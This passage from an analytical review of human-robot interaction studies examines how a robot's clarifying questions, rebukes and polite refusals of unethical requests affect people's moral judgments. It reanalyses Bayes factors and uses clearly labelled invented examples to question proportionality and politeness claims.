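In both rows, ratings rise by two points from before the exchange to after the question, as in the 2019 experiment, and are two points higher after the question than after the refusal, as in 2022. Yet in the first row the clarifying question has no effect. So the two experiments together do not establish that a clarifying question weakens a norm. Jackson and Williams are careful about this in 2022, writing that their refusal reinforced the norm against stealing "or at least avoided weakening" it.

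The ratings probably reflect both viewers' own moral judgments and the wording of the refusal. The robot called stealing "forbidden" twice in one sentence, and viewers then had to choose a point between "impermissible" and "permissible". They were also rating whether it would be permissible *for the robot* to comply, just after it had said that its rules prohibited this. Some viewers may have been reporting what they had heard about Pepper's rules instead of judging the theft.

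In the Battleship films, viewers judged the request much the same whether the robot's reply was mild or harsh. Both replies expressed disapproval, so this comparison leaves open whether people judge a request differently when a robot objects than when it doesn't.

Someone choosing between these two replies for an office robot can prefer the refusal under either row of the table, so the mixture doesn't affect that choice. It does matter for the 2019 paper's stronger claim that robots may weaken moral norms by asking questions. In the first row, the robot's question only fails to undo the effect of the person's order. A robot that changed the subject, or hadn't heard the order, would have left people in the same state.

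The missing rating would not be difficult to collect. Researchers could stop the film after the order, ask for a rating, and then play the reply. Leaving out the reply would be less useful, since a robot that stands in silence after an order to steal might seem to approve. But if researchers stopped the film, people would again answer the same question twice, which the 2022 design avoided by having no first round of questions. It would be best to split people into groups and ask each person only once.

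The film with the question also ends before the person answers. If the person had said "the green one", Pepper would presumably have refused. Jackson and Williams accept that seeing this refusal might shrink the difference between the groups, but they doubt it would remove it, since refusing to steal one box doesn't rule out stealing the other. They add that their method would still reach the refusal two turns sooner.

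The researchers' expectation is reasonable for the view people attribute to the robot. The effect on people's own views is harder to predict, and the four experiments don't help predict it. All of the clarification dialogues end with the question, so the researchers measured opinions only when the robot seemed most willing to comply, a moment that would usually last a few seconds in ordinary use.

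### A weaker norm or new beliefs about the facts

Suppose a woman sees a man smash the window of a parked car on a hot day and is outraged. She then notices a small child inside and decides he was right. She now rates the act as much more permissible because she has learned something about this particular car, but she is no more relaxed about property damage in general.

People's ratings of how permissible an action is depend on both the rule they apply and their beliefs about the situation. Jackson and Williams (2018) suggested three inferences to explain the higher ratings, two of which would leave the rule unchanged.

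Beliefs about the facts probably played some part. In the text studies, the researchers told people that the robot had received ethical training, so people could sensibly take its question about which computer to destroy as evidence that nothing was wrong with destroying one. In the 2019 films, Pepper knows that Dan's experiment has been running all night. A viewer who then hears it ask only "left or right?" could suppose that the experiment has finished, that Dan has agreed, or that the computer was due to be thrown out anyway.

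Jackson and Williams consider the possibility that the computer was already broken. They reply that, before hearing the order, participants clearly thought it wrong to knock one over. That shows people started out believing the computers were worth protecting, but the exchange may have changed their minds, and a rating taken beforehand can't rule that out.

Their more careful wording partly avoids the problem. They usually say the robot weakens people's "contextual application" of a norm, or their sense of how strongly it applies in the situation they share with the robot. That description would fit a viewer who has decided the computer is scrap. It is a much smaller claim than the paper's title, which refers to weakening "human moral norms".

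Viewers had fewer innocent explanations to choose from with the cash box than with the computers. The person uses the word "steal", which implies that the owner has not agreed, and gives a selfish motive. Viewers might still have taken the order as a joke and the robot's question as playing along. This experiment also gave the weakest evidence about people's own views, a factor of 18.7, despite having the largest of the four samples. This is what one would expect if beliefs about the computers had produced a good part of the earlier effects.

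The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the 2022 experiment also used a different act and rating scale, and it had no earlier rating to subtract, which by itself makes an effect harder to detect.

Researchers could test the two explanations by asking people about a computer in another laboratory, or about a printer. People should become more tolerant in these cases too if the norm has weakened, but not if they have merely revised their beliefs about these two computers. Researchers could also ask people directly whether they thought the computer worked and whose it was. Jackson and Williams favour live experiments with open-ended interviews because they consider online questionnaires poorly suited to finding out what people inferred.

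A mistaken belief about the facts can still do harm, since Dan loses his data whether his colleague has stopped caring about other people's property or wrongly thinks the machine is spare. But the mistaken belief is much easier to correct, because someone only has to mention that the experiment is still running. A weakened norm would be more worrying because people would carry it into situations where the robot had said nothing.

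These ratings measured only what participants thought it would be permissible for the robot to do. The researchers did not ask whether it would be permissible for the person in the film, or for participants themselves, to knock over the computer. Since people may judge robots by different moral standards, a viewer could become more lenient towards Pepper without becoming more lenient towards people.

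### Whether anyone acts differently

These experiments did not test whether people acted on their judgments. The researchers collected the second ratings within minutes of the first, so the results don't show whether an effect would last until the next day. Jackson and Williams list this among their open questions, along with whether the influence ends when people leave the room and whether it depends on how many others are present. They say the findings would be much more concerning if a robot's words measurably changed what people do.

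The closest evidence on conduct comes from an experiment by Briggs and Scheutz in which a Nao robot protests against knocking down its own red tower of cans. In *When Robots Object*, a follow-up with the same task, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz report that about half of the people in the original protest group left the red tower standing. The comparison group differed in that the robot did not protest, and everyone in it had the tower knocked down.

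The follow-up tested whether the effect depended on the robot's voice. The researchers analysed results from 42 students at Tufts, after excluding 11 others because of technical faults. They told the students that the study was testing a language interface, that they had to topple at least one of three towers, and that toppling more would make the test better. The robot spoke to half of the students, while for the other half its words appeared on a laptop screen after a beep.

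The protests became more emotional as the student insisted. The robot first objected that it had only just built the tower, then pleaded that it had worked really hard on it. The third time, it said "Please, no", knelt, and put its head in its hands. The speaking robot also sobbed, while the silent one displayed a crying emoticon.

Eight of the 21 students left the red tower standing when the robot protested aloud, and 11 of 21 did so when it protested in writing. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Briggs and colleagues conclude that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, but more students held back in the written condition. The safer reading is that written protest also worked, though even that depends on a comparison with the earlier study, because the follow-up had no group without a protest.

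After the robot protested, 29 of the students turned it towards a different tower, but 13 of them came back a few minutes later and had it knock down the red one. So the protest influenced nearly half of the students who backed off only briefly.

The students' explanations give little support to the idea that they took the protest as a moral judgement. In the spoken condition, four of the six who explained themselves mentioned the robot's emotional display, and the other two mentioned its general reluctance. In the written condition, ten of 11 mentioned its reluctance and one mentioned its crying posture. Pity for the robot doing the work can't fully explain the effect, since Briggs and Scheutz had found earlier that the effect did not depend on whether the protesting robot was also the one that would suffer.

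The comparison between the towers and the computers is also limited because toppling the cans was the assigned task and harmed nobody. The students were not breaking any obvious rule until the robot gave them a reason to hesitate. In the clarification experiments, the act was wrong from the start, and the concern is that the robot's question makes people care less about that. The tower experiments show that an emotional objection can stop some people from doing something they were free to do, but not that a neutral question would encourage anyone to do something wrong.

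The same set-up could be adapted to test that. A student, instead of the robot, could build the red tower and ask for it to be left alone. When ordered to topple it, the robot could either ask "From the left or from the right?" or say nothing and wait for the order to be repeated. If more people went through with the order after the question than after the silence, that would be evidence that the robot's reply affects what people do. The test would do no harm beyond knocking over some cans.

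## Should a worse request get a harsher refusal?

An office robot has good reason to refuse an order to steal a cash box instead of asking which box to take, but that doesn't settle how strongly it should object. In their paper on the Battleship films, Jackson and colleagues hypothesised that the best refusal carries a face threat proportional to how severely the command violates a norm. Under this principle of proportionality, a robot would gently question a request that involves a minor violation and openly condemn one that involves a serious violation.

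They argue that a robot that scolds someone over a trifle may lose people's trust and goodwill, which makes the team work less well. A robot that refuses very politely to take part in a flagrant wrong may seem to tolerate it, which could weaken the norm and lower people's opinion of the robot. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, connect the principle with work by the psychologists Rai and Fiske, who count proportionality among people's basic moral motives. People want rewards and punishments to fit what someone has done.

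### The hint and the wallet

Jackson and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 60 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, excluding two who could not identify the robot they had just watched. The remaining 58 first watched a one-minute film of the Battleship lesson, then rated how likeable, polite and direct the robot was.

They then watched four pairs of films. In the first film of each pair, the student left alone with Pepper asks either for a hint about how to win or for a look in the absent student's wallet. In the second, Pepper replies with either a doubting question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...?") or a rebuke. Everyone saw each request with each reply, in one of four balanced orders.

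After each pair, participants gave ratings from 0 to 100. For harshness, politeness and directness, the scale ran from "not enough" to "too much", so 50 was ideal. The researchers predicted that these ratings would be closest to 50, and the robot most likeable, when the mild request got a mild reply or the serious request got a harsh one. The table shows the results, with Bayes factors in brackets where the researchers reported them.

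| | Hint, question | Hint, rebuke | Wallet, question | Wallet, rebuke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harshness | about right (1.4) | too harsh (88,850) | too mild (2.7) | about right (3.0) |
| Likeability | no clear change | fell (96) | no clear change | no clear change |
| Politeness | no clear change | fell (7.6) to about right (2.3) | rose (7.2) to much too polite (23 million) | no clear change |
| Directness | fell slightly (2.9), still a little high | no clear change | fell sharply (57,286) to about right (2.3) | no clear change |

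The harshness ratings follow the prediction. Viewers clearly thought the rebuke too harsh for someone who wanted a hint, and they liked the robot less for it. There is only weak evidence that they found the question too mild for someone who wanted to go through a wallet, and asking it did not make the robot less likeable. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a designer who is unsure should err towards the milder reply.

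Bayes factors exaggerate the contrast, because they grow very quickly with the size of an effect. The effect sizes can be roughly estimated from the number of participants, assuming the researchers used their software's default settings. On average, the rebuke for the hint was about 0.8 standard deviations above the ideal harshness, and the question about the wallet was about 0.3 below it. The loss of likeability was about half a standard deviation. Viewers probably did notice that the question was too mild, but it missed the ideal by less than half as much as the rebuke did.

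The other two measures, politeness and directness, fit the hypothesis less well. After only seeing Pepper explain a game, viewers already rated it too polite and too direct, at about 60 on both scales. As a result, they rated politeness most suitable when the rebuke was paired with the hint, though they also considered that pair far too harsh. They rated directness most suitable when the question was paired with the wallet, which is also a mismatch.

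Jackson and colleagues argue that if Pepper's politeness had been about right at first, only the matched replies would have kept it there. That is a fair extrapolation from the changes they measured, but nobody has tested it with a robot whose manners people already liked. They accept that the directness results do not directly support their hypothesis, and suggest that either the robot should be less direct in general or their question was flawed. A flawed question seems quite likely, because politeness theory treats indirectness as a way of being polite, so it is odd for viewers to find the same robot both too direct and too polite.

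The harshness result may also partly reflect the study's design. Jackson and colleagues showed everyone all four pairs because, in unpublished trials, ratings had been hard to interpret without a point of comparison. But a viewer who has just heard Pepper respond mildly to a request will be more struck by a rebuke for the same request, and outside an experiment people usually hear only one reply.

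The hint may also have been a poor example of a minor wrong. In the unpublished trials, people who had not yet heard a reply rated whether the robot could permissibly give a hint, and their ratings were spread fairly evenly across the scale. This disagreement is understandable, since Pepper was there to teach the game. A viewer who sees nothing wrong with asking a teacher for a hint would consider the rebuke unfounded rather than too harsh. A better test would use a request that nearly everyone considers slightly wrong.

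Two levels of severity are also too few to establish proportionality. A robot that used the doubting question below some threshold of severity and the rebuke above it would have done equally well in this experiment. Researchers would need at least three requests and three replies to distinguish proportional refusals from this two-step rule.

### Whether a mild reply looks like tolerance

Jackson and colleagues also asked how permissible it would be for Pepper to comply. A rebuke did not make compliance seem less permissible than a question did, although they had predicted it would. They had expected the request to matter most, and the model in which ratings depended only on the request was about five times better supported than the next best, which added an effect of the reply.

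This seems to conflict with the clarification experiments. The researchers suggest that the results differ because a clarification request implies that the robot is willing to comply, while the doubting question and the rebuke do not.

If they are right, a mild reply to a serious request need not look like tolerance, which removes one of the two reasons for a harsh reply. The robot may only need to express some disapproval, however mild.

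However, the design makes this finding less secure than its Bayes factor suggests. Each person rated the wallet request twice, once with each reply. Someone who has already decided how wrong it is to search a classmate's wallet has little reason to change their answer a minute later because the robot used a different tone. Jackson and colleagues could have avoided this problem by comparing only the first pair each person saw, but that would have left just 14 or 15 people per pair.

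### Noticing a mismatch and preferring a match

People may notice when a refusal is too harsh or too mild, and they may also prefer a refusal that fits the request. Jackson and colleagues treat evidence for either claim as support for their hypothesis, but the two claims predict different patterns in the ratings, and only the second gives a designer a reason to make refusals harsher. The following analysis is not in their paper, and its numbers are invented.

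Suppose asking for a hint has severity 2 and asking about the wallet has severity 4. Suppose also that the question has harshness 2 and the rebuke has harshness 4. A perfectly proportional judge subtracts severity from harshness to decide whether a reply is too mild or too harsh. The table shows the result, along with three ways it could affect how much the judge likes the robot.

| Request and reply | Too mild (−) or too harsh (+) | Liking, if any mismatch costs | Liking, if only excess harshness costs | Liking, if every rebuke costs |
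|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint, question | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Hint, rebuke | +2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wallet, question | −2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Wallet, rebuke | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the column for "too mild" or "too harsh", the request and the reply do not interact. Changing the reply from the question to the rebuke adds 2 for either request, and changing the request from the hint to the wallet subtracts 2 for either reply. A judge with a perfect sense of proportion therefore produces two separate effects that add together. An analyst who expected proportionality to appear as an interaction would wrongly conclude from these ratings that the judge had no sense of proportion.

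If people instead prefer a match, and like the robot less whenever its refusal is too mild or too harsh for the request, then a rebuke would lower liking by 2 for the hint and raise it by 2 for the wallet, compared with a question. On a graph, the lines for the two requests would cross. Averaged over both requests, the question and the rebuke would be equally popular.

The harshness ratings from 2019 fit the additive pattern. The data supported the model with separate effects of request and reply about five times more strongly than the model that also included an interaction. Since the two matched pairs were also rated near 50, this is good evidence that viewers judged harshness relative to the request.

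The crossover did not appear for likeability. The model with two separate effects had a Bayes factor of 10.31, and adding an interaction reduced it to 6.94. The ratio is 1.49, which is almost no evidence either way. A reader who thought an interaction was 50% likely would lower that to about 40%. There was moderate evidence, a Bayes factor of 9.5, that the reply affected liking overall, which would not happen if people only preferred replies that matched the request.

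So the choice is mainly between the last two columns. The individual comparisons look more like the column in which only excess harshness lowers likeability, because likeability clearly fell after the rebuke for the hint but not after the rebuke about the wallet. But a clear fall in one case and an unclear one in the other don't show that the falls differ, and the comparison of models could not settle the question.

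A designer who wants people to like the robot has no reason to choose the rebuke, because the question does at least as well for both requests. The experiment supports a rule against scolding people over small things much better than a rule that robots should scold them over large ones. Some later papers describe the result more broadly. Wen and Williams write that people view robots less favourably when their replies are miscalibrated, and *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* (Jackson, Williams and Smith, 2020) attributes reduced likeability to a failure to calibrate. In the original data, only the reply that was too harsh had this effect.

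Viewers who chose "not harsh enough" did, to an extent, want a harsher reply. But their complaint was small and did not measurably lower their opinion of the robot, just as people often think a referee or a teacher was a bit soft without thinking any less of them. Likeability may also be the wrong measure of which reply people prefer, since they can approve of a stern reply without warming to whoever gives it. A rating of how appropriate the reply was would be a better test.

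The later politeness experiments used both kinds of scale. When Mott and colleagues asked whether replies were too polite or too harsh for the request, they found two strong effects and evidence against an interaction. They concluded that this did not support their proportionality hypothesis, although proportional judgment would produce exactly this pattern. The 2024 experiment found an interaction for appropriateness, but the 2026 replication was inconclusive.

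### What people want a rebuke to achieve

Ratings of harshness do not explain why a reply seems wrong, so Mott and Williams (2023) asked people to explain their judgments in their own words. Mott's doctoral dissertation (2024), *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, gives a fuller account.

The researchers recruited 40 people online, aged 19 to 64, and asked them to imagine their first day as the "Robot Behavior Designer" for a team of humans and robots. In one scene, a teammate makes a sexist remark to Pepper. Participants chose the best and worst of several replies, including an apology, a reasoned argument and a personal attack. They then suggested improvements to storyboards in which robots answered other sexist remarks much too harshly or much too mildly.

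Participants of different ages, genders and occupations largely agreed that a good reply should teach the offender something. They disliked attacks because an offender who feels attacked will stop listening or retaliate. One man objected that harsh criticism ends the conversation "instead of getting at the why". They disliked apologies because these also teach the offender nothing, and they shift the blame to the robot. If Pepper says it feels terrible, any women on the team learn that they should apologise when someone insults them.

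This may explain why the mild reply in the Battleship films did so little damage. An apology and a doubting question are both gentle, but the question leaves responsibility with the student who wants to look in the wallet. Viewers may care more about whether a reply blames the right person than about how harsh it is.

If a rebuke is meant to teach, its harshness also shouldn't depend only on how serious the offence was. Someone who does serious wrong out of ignorance may need an explanation more than a reprimand. Several participants accepted deliberately excessive harshness when the offender was beyond teaching. One woman thought that Lucas was only trying to provoke Pepper, and that an attack would put him in his place and let the team get on with its work. Others accepted excessive harshness as a way to defend oneself or support bystanders. On this view, a robot should consider how the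 offender is likely to respond and who else is listening, as well as how bad the offence was.

Participants disagreed about who should give rebukes. Some thought everyone in a team shares the responsibility, while others left it to managers and leaders. People who expected robots to behave like teammates tended to hold them to the custom they followed themselves. Some didn't want robots to give rebukes at all. One man thought everybody should speak up about problems at work, but that someone who pays for a robot wants it to do its tasks and not challenge their beliefs.

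The study is better at revealing people's reasons than at testing the principle. Mott and Williams deliberately wrote bad replies for the storyboards, so criticism of those replies was to be expected. The survey also concerned insults rather than commands, so the robot had nothing to refuse. After consulting their ethics board, the researchers left out remarks containing slurs, threats or references to violence. The results therefore provide little evidence about the most severe cases, where the argument for harshness should be strongest. Mott and Williams conclude that choosing a reply is much more complicated than matching its severity to that of the remark.

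### Why proportionality is hard to compute

A robot can follow the principle only if its software can turn severity and face threat into numbers and compare them. Wen and Williams wrote down a simple model of how this might work, which they call naive, mainly to expose what it leaves out. It gives each possible reply a value:

value = moral value + social value

The moral value is how much the reply would correct people's beliefs about the severity of the violation. For each observer, including the violator, it is

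|actual severity − severity the observer believes| − |actual severity − severity the reply conveys|

The first term is how wrong the observer is now, and the second is how wrong they would be if they accepted the robot's assessment. The model sums this over all observers. The social value is negative. For each observer, its size is the face threat of the reply multiplied by how much the violator cares about looking good to that observer.

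An example with invented numbers shows how the problem arises. Suppose that searching the wallet has a severity of 8 out of 10, but the student and one bystander both rate it 4. The doubting question conveys a severity of 5 and has a face threat of 1, while the rebuke conveys a severity of 8 and has a face threat of 4. The student cares equally about both observers, so each has a weight of 1.

| Reply | Moral value | Social value | Total |
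|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 2 × (4 − 3) = 2 | −2 × 1 = −2 | 0 |
| Rebuke | 2 × (4 − 0) = 8 | −2 × 4 = −8 | 0 |

The two replies tie. If the programmer had measured face threat in units twice as large, its numbers would be halved, the totals would be 1 for the question and 4 for the rebuke, and the robot would choose the rebuke. With units half as large, the totals would be −2 and −8, and the robot would choose the question, even though nothing about the student or the wallet has changed. The model needs an exchange rate between misjudged severity and lost face, which neither politeness theory nor the experiments provide. Rating both from 0 to 100 does not help, because a point on one scale need not be worth a point on the other.

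The formulas have two further consequences that Wen and Williams do not discuss. First, what an observer already believes does not depend on the reply, so it cannot affect which reply scores highest. The robot would choose the same words for people who know that stealing is wrong as for people who have no idea. Second, the severity of the reply may not match the severity of the request. If face threat rises steadily with the severity a reply conveys, the best reply conveys exactly the right severity when each extra point of severity adds less than one point of face threat. When it adds more, the best reply is always the mildest one available, however bad the request. Whether the robot responds proportionally therefore depends on the missing exchange rate between severity and face threat.

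Wen and Williams also consider adding a penalty for conveying the wrong severity, which could be larger for a robot teacher than for a robot tour guide. With this penalty, matching the severity exactly would be worthwhile even if it caused a greater loss of face, but designers would also have to choose the size of the penalty.

Context makes both sides of the calculation less certain. The model assumes the robot knows how bad a request actually is, but people from different cultures, and often from the same one, disagree about which acts are wrong and how wrong they are. Wen and Williams suggest asking particular communities which norms they follow. That would help a robot in a single school more than one in an airport.

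Face threat depends on who is present. In the simple model, adding more bystanders like the first multiplies the moral and social values equally, so the size of the audience doesn't affect the choice. Wen and Williams point out that loss of face probably doesn't add up this way. Going from two onlookers to 12 matters much more to the person being criticised than going from 102 to 112. If a programmer corrects only this part of the model, the moral benefit keeps growing with the crowd while the embarrassment levels off, so the robot becomes more likely to rebuke people in front of large audiences, which is the opposite of what many people would want.

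The exchange also affects observers differently. A victim may be glad that the robot spoke up, or may feel that it made them look helpless and took away their chance to answer for themselves. Someone who has innocently done the same thing may also feel accused. Face threat can have benefits too. Wen and Williams mention that a harsh reply may comfort victims or be easier to remember, and that Confucian ethics values shame as part of moral growth. But a robot that gave these benefits much weight might start looking for opportunities to shame people in public.

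Without an established way to weigh these effects against each other, researchers can choose their own weights. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a simulation for training software to decide when and how a robot should refuse risky commands, such as lifting a crate that is too heavy for it. The software can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative or refuse in one of four styles. It is trained on a single reward that combines safety, progress on the task, the simulated person's trust and the blame the robot receives. Safety has the most weight, followed by the task and then the social factors.

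Kuzmenko and Shvai used people's ratings of written scenes to estimate how refusals affect trust. However, they chose the reward weights in pilot runs to make training results reproducible, so the weights do not measure how much safety people would give up for trust. The reward also gives the same bonus for an empathic refusal, or for one that offers an alternative, whether the command is slightly risky or very dangerous. It has no term that would make refusals harsher as requests get worse.

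## Which forms of politeness do people accept from a robot that refuses?

A robot can soften a refusal in several ways. It could apologise, joke about the request, call the speaker a friend, or hint at its disapproval without stating it. The mild reply in the Battleship films was always a doubting question, so the ratings don't show which kinds of softening people accept. In 2024, Mott and colleagues compared four replies, each based on a politeness strategy from Brown and Levinson's theory:

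- Bald on record means speaking plainly, with nothing to soften the message. The robot says, "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable."
- Positive politeness appeals to the listener's wish for approval, through familiar language and signs of belonging to the same group. The robot says, "Hey friend, I see you might be getting impatient for Sam to come back." It then asks, "Well, aren't you trying to get us written up today?"
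- Negative politeness appeals to the listener's wish to be free from imposition, through formality, apology and references to general rules. The robot says that it is sorry, and that it has a duty to remind the listener that "on this team, we don't ask such things."
- Off-record speech hides the criticism in vague language. The robot says, "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say."

Simpler names for these replies are blunt, familiar, formal and vague. In Brown and Levinson's theory, this order runs from the greatest face threat to the least.

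Mott and colleagues classed the blunt and formal replies as direct and the other two as indirect. They expected people to find indirect replies less appropriate and less natural from a robot. A robot that calls someone "friend" implies a closeness it may not have, which can seem insincere or creepy. People may also feel that a robot has no standing to tease them.

### Asking for a teammate's pay code

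The 2024 experiment had 31 participants from the Colorado School of Mines, most of them young. Each played Riley, one of two teammates, and sat at a table with a half-built circuit, a tablet showing a clock and a score, and an empty place for the other teammate, Sam. The robot was a Furhat, a talking robotic head, with its most machine-like face. In the story, it explained the steps, kept the time and score, and would give both teammates codes for collecting their pay.

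While Sam was supposedly in the restroom, a laptop prompted the participant to make four improper requests of the robot: to reveal Sam's pay code, shave five minutes off the team's time, agree that Sam was unqualified, and pretend not to recognise Sam when he came back. Each participant heard all four replies to each request and rated the 16 exchanges on scales from 1 to 7. Unusually for this field, the robot was replying to the person giving the ratings, although that person was only acting a part.

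For the 2026 replication, Mott and colleagues recruited 200 people online. Their average age was 39, and nearly all were from North America. They read the same story with pictures, then watched four films of about ten seconds each, in which a different person played Riley. Each participant saw every request once and every reply once, so about 50 people rated each pairing. Afterwards, they wrote what else they would want to know if they were judging the robot in a real workplace.

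The replication tested a larger and more varied group of people, but it used the same robot, voice, requests and replies. Mott had already reported both experiments in her 2024 dissertation, so the replication wasn't a later check on a finished result.

### Appropriate but too polite

The table shows the average ratings for each reply, with 2024 first and 2026 second. For proportionality, 4 means the reply was about as harsh as the request was wrong, and a lower number means it was too polite. A dash marks averages missing from the 2024 paper.

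| Rating from 1 to 7 | Blunt | Familiar | Formal | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the request | – / 5.24 | – / 5.13 | – / 5.10 | – / 4.97 |
| Politeness (7 is harshest) | 4.95 / 3.83 | 3.27 / 3.18 | 2.19 / 2.25 | 2.93 / 3.13 |
| Proportionality (4 is a match) | 4.02 / 3.75 | 3.30 / 3.39 | 2.77 / 2.90 | 2.89 / 3.35 |
| Effectiveness | 5.32 / 5.17 | 4.12 / 4.63 | 5.00 / 5.13 | 3.65 / 4.05 |
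| Appropriateness | 5.11 / 5.76 | 4.62 / 5.24 | 5.85 / 6.14 | 4.62 / 5.14 |
| Naturalness | – / 4.69 | – / 4.76 | – / 4.91 | – / 4.58 |

Both groups rated the formal reply the most appropriate. In the replication, the evidence that it was rated above the blunt reply was moderate (Bayes factor 4.4), while the evidence that it was rated above the familiar and vague replies was much stronger (Bayes factors in the millions or higher). People also thought the formal reply was as likely to be effective as the blunt one. The data were about nine times more likely if the two did not differ on this measure than if they did.

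On average, people considered the formal reply the most appropriate, even though they rated it more than a point too polite for the request. They rated the blunt reply the most proportionate in both experiments.

On average, people rated all four replies above the midpoint for appropriateness, and even the vague reply averaged 5.14 in the replication. The formal reply scored higher than the blunt one by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and higher than the vague one by about three quarters.

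According to Brown and Levinson's theory, the vague reply should be the most polite, but people rated the formal reply as more polite. In the replication, they rated the vague reply about as polite as the familiar one. Mott and colleagues suggest that a robot struggles to deliver an offhand remark lightly, so the vague reply may have sounded passive-aggressive.

The experiments differ most in how harsh participants found the blunt reply. The 2024 participants rated it almost a point harsher than the midpoint of the scale. The online participants rated it slightly on the polite side, although the robot told someone that their request was "absolutely wrong". Being told this in person may feel harsher than watching someone else hear it. But the 2024 participants were also younger, and they heard the blunt reply four times among milder ones, which could have made it stand out.

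An earlier experiment suggests that whether people prefer polite wording can depend on whether they take part or watch. In *Let Me Tell You!* (2014), Strait, Canning and Scheutz had robots teach people to draw simple pictures, using either plain instructions or polite ones with praise and phrases such as "let's". Of the 15 people who watched films of someone else being taught, 12 preferred the polite instructions. Among those who did the drawing themselves, 9 of 15 preferred the plain instructions when the robot was in the room, and 9 of 15 did when it taught them remotely.

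These groups are small, and giving instructions is different from refusing. But if watching makes people more favourable to indirect speech, the films in the replication should have helped the indirect replies. The direct replies still did better, though their average lead in effectiveness fell from 1.3 points to 0.8.

Across the four requests, people thought the request about as wrong after "What a thing to say" as after the blunt reply. In the replication, the Bayes factor was 0.06, so the data were about 17 times more likely if the reply had no effect. Mott and colleagues asked about wrongness mainly to check that the requests differed in severity, but the answers also help show whether a mild reply weakens a norm. Each online participant rated each request only once, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer, as viewers of the Battleship films could. This is good evidence that a robot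 can refuse mildly without making misconduct seem acceptable, at least when the refusal doesn't imply that the robot will comply.

The ratings also did not support the prediction that indirect replies would seem less natural. The 2024 result was inconclusive, and the replication data were about four times more likely if the reply made no difference to naturalness than if it did. Even so, Mott and colleagues write that people find indirect wording "uncanny", and they recommend direct wording partly to avoid sounding unnatural. The ratings support that recommendation only on grounds of effectiveness and appropriateness.

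### Testing bounded proportionality

Based on the 2024 results, Mott and colleagues proposed bounded proportionality, the principle that a robot should adjust its harshness to the severity of the violation but use only direct, formal wording. In their scenario, the robot would use the blunt reply for violations with material consequences (pay codes and cheating) and the formal reply for those with emotional consequences (bullying and pranks).

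The advice to vary the robot's reply was based on evidence that the best reply depended on the request. The Bayes factors for this interaction between reply and request were 34.5 for appropriateness and 13.5 for effectiveness. The next table compares the 2024 results for the blunt and formal replies to each request.

| Request | Wrongness | Appropriateness, blunt | Appropriateness, formal | Effectiveness, blunt | Effectiveness, formal |
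|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay code | 5.86 | 5.77 | 5.87 | 5.78 | 5.32 |
| Cheating | 5.18 | 5.48 | 6.07 | 5.84 | 5.03 |
| Bullying | 5.10 | 4.45 | 5.68 | 4.74 | 4.71 |
| Prank | 3.78 | 4.74 | 5.77 | 4.94 | 4.94 |

The formal reply was rated more appropriate on average than the blunt reply for every request, though the two were practically equal for the pay code. The strong interaction for appropriateness mainly reflects how much worse the blunt reply did with bullying and the prank, so it gives no reason to switch to the blunt reply. The case for bluntness depends on effectiveness, where the blunt reply scored about half a point higher for the pay code and 0.8 higher for cheating.

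These differences also don't follow severity closely. People judged cheating and bullying equally wrong, but the blunt reply scored about a point higher on both measures for cheating than for bullying. They judged the prank much less wrong than the bullying, yet rated the blunt reply no less appropriate for the prank. The kind of request may matter more than its severity. In the story, the robot kept the time and gave out the pay codes, so people may have felt it had the authority to be firm about those, but not about a remark on Sam's competence.

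The replication weakened the case for switching. For appropriateness, the interaction had a Bayes factor of 1.28, which would raise an undecided reader's confidence in it only from 50% to 56%. For effectiveness, the factor was 0.12, so the data were about eight times more likely if the best reply did not depend on the request. A reader who began undecided about the effectiveness interaction would have been 93% confident in it after the first experiment and about 62% confident after the second. The 62% is rough because it assumes that both experiments tested the same pattern, and the replies could have varied differently in each.

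Mott and colleagues describe the replication as stronger evidence for bounded proportionality, since people preferred direct replies whatever the request. That preference supports the limit on style, but if the same replies do best for every request, there is less reason to vary them. The paper still recommends switching between blunt and formal replies.

Readers can use the averages to compare a robot that switches with one that doesn't. The 2026 figures for switching are based on the assumption that one reply has the same advantage over the other for every request.

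| What the robot does | Appropriateness, 2024 / 2026 | Effectiveness, 2024 / 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the formal reply | 5.85 / 6.14 | 5.00 / 5.13 |
| Always uses the blunt reply | 5.11 / 5.76 | 5.32 / 5.17 |
| Uses blunt for pay codes and cheating, formal for the rest | 5.68 / 5.95 | 5.32 / 5.15 |

In 2024, switching scored about 0.3 points higher on effectiveness than always being formal, but about 0.2 lower on appropriateness. In the replication, it scored almost no higher on effectiveness and again about 0.2 lower on appropriateness. A robot that always used the formal reply would therefore have done at least as well with the online participants, without having to work out how serious each request was.

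These results leave open whether a robot should ever be harsher. Mott and colleagues point out that all four violations were only questions or requests, and that people may care more about a mismatch when somebody slaps a colleague or uses hate speech. The online participants also did not find even the harshest reply at all harsh. The advice to respond more harshly to worse wrongs has little support for the requests in these experiments and remains largely untested for severe wrongs.

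### A direct style or a clear answer

The evidence favoring direct wording is stronger, but the replies differed in more than style. The blunt reply opens with "No", and the formal reply states that the team has a rule against such requests, but neither indirect reply refuses. Someone who asks for a pay code and hears "What a thing to say" learns that the robot is surprised, but not whether it will hand over the code. Direct replies may therefore have done better partly because they gave a clear answer.

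One online participant complained that for some requests the robot "didn't even give a yes or no", and wondered how a teammate was supposed to know which it meant. Mott and colleagues treat such comments as evidence against indirect language, but the comments are at least as much evidence against unclear answers.

The 2024 ratings for individual requests fit this explanation. People rated the vague reply least effective for the pay code (3.23), where a clear "no" matters most, and most effective for bullying (3.87). The other averages imply that its appropriateness for bullying was about 4.96, above the blunt reply's 4.45. Riley had told the robot to agree with an insult, so not agreeing was already a way to decline, and "What a thing to say" is an ordinary response to an insult. The differences are modest and have other possible explanations, but direct replies were not rated higher every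 time.

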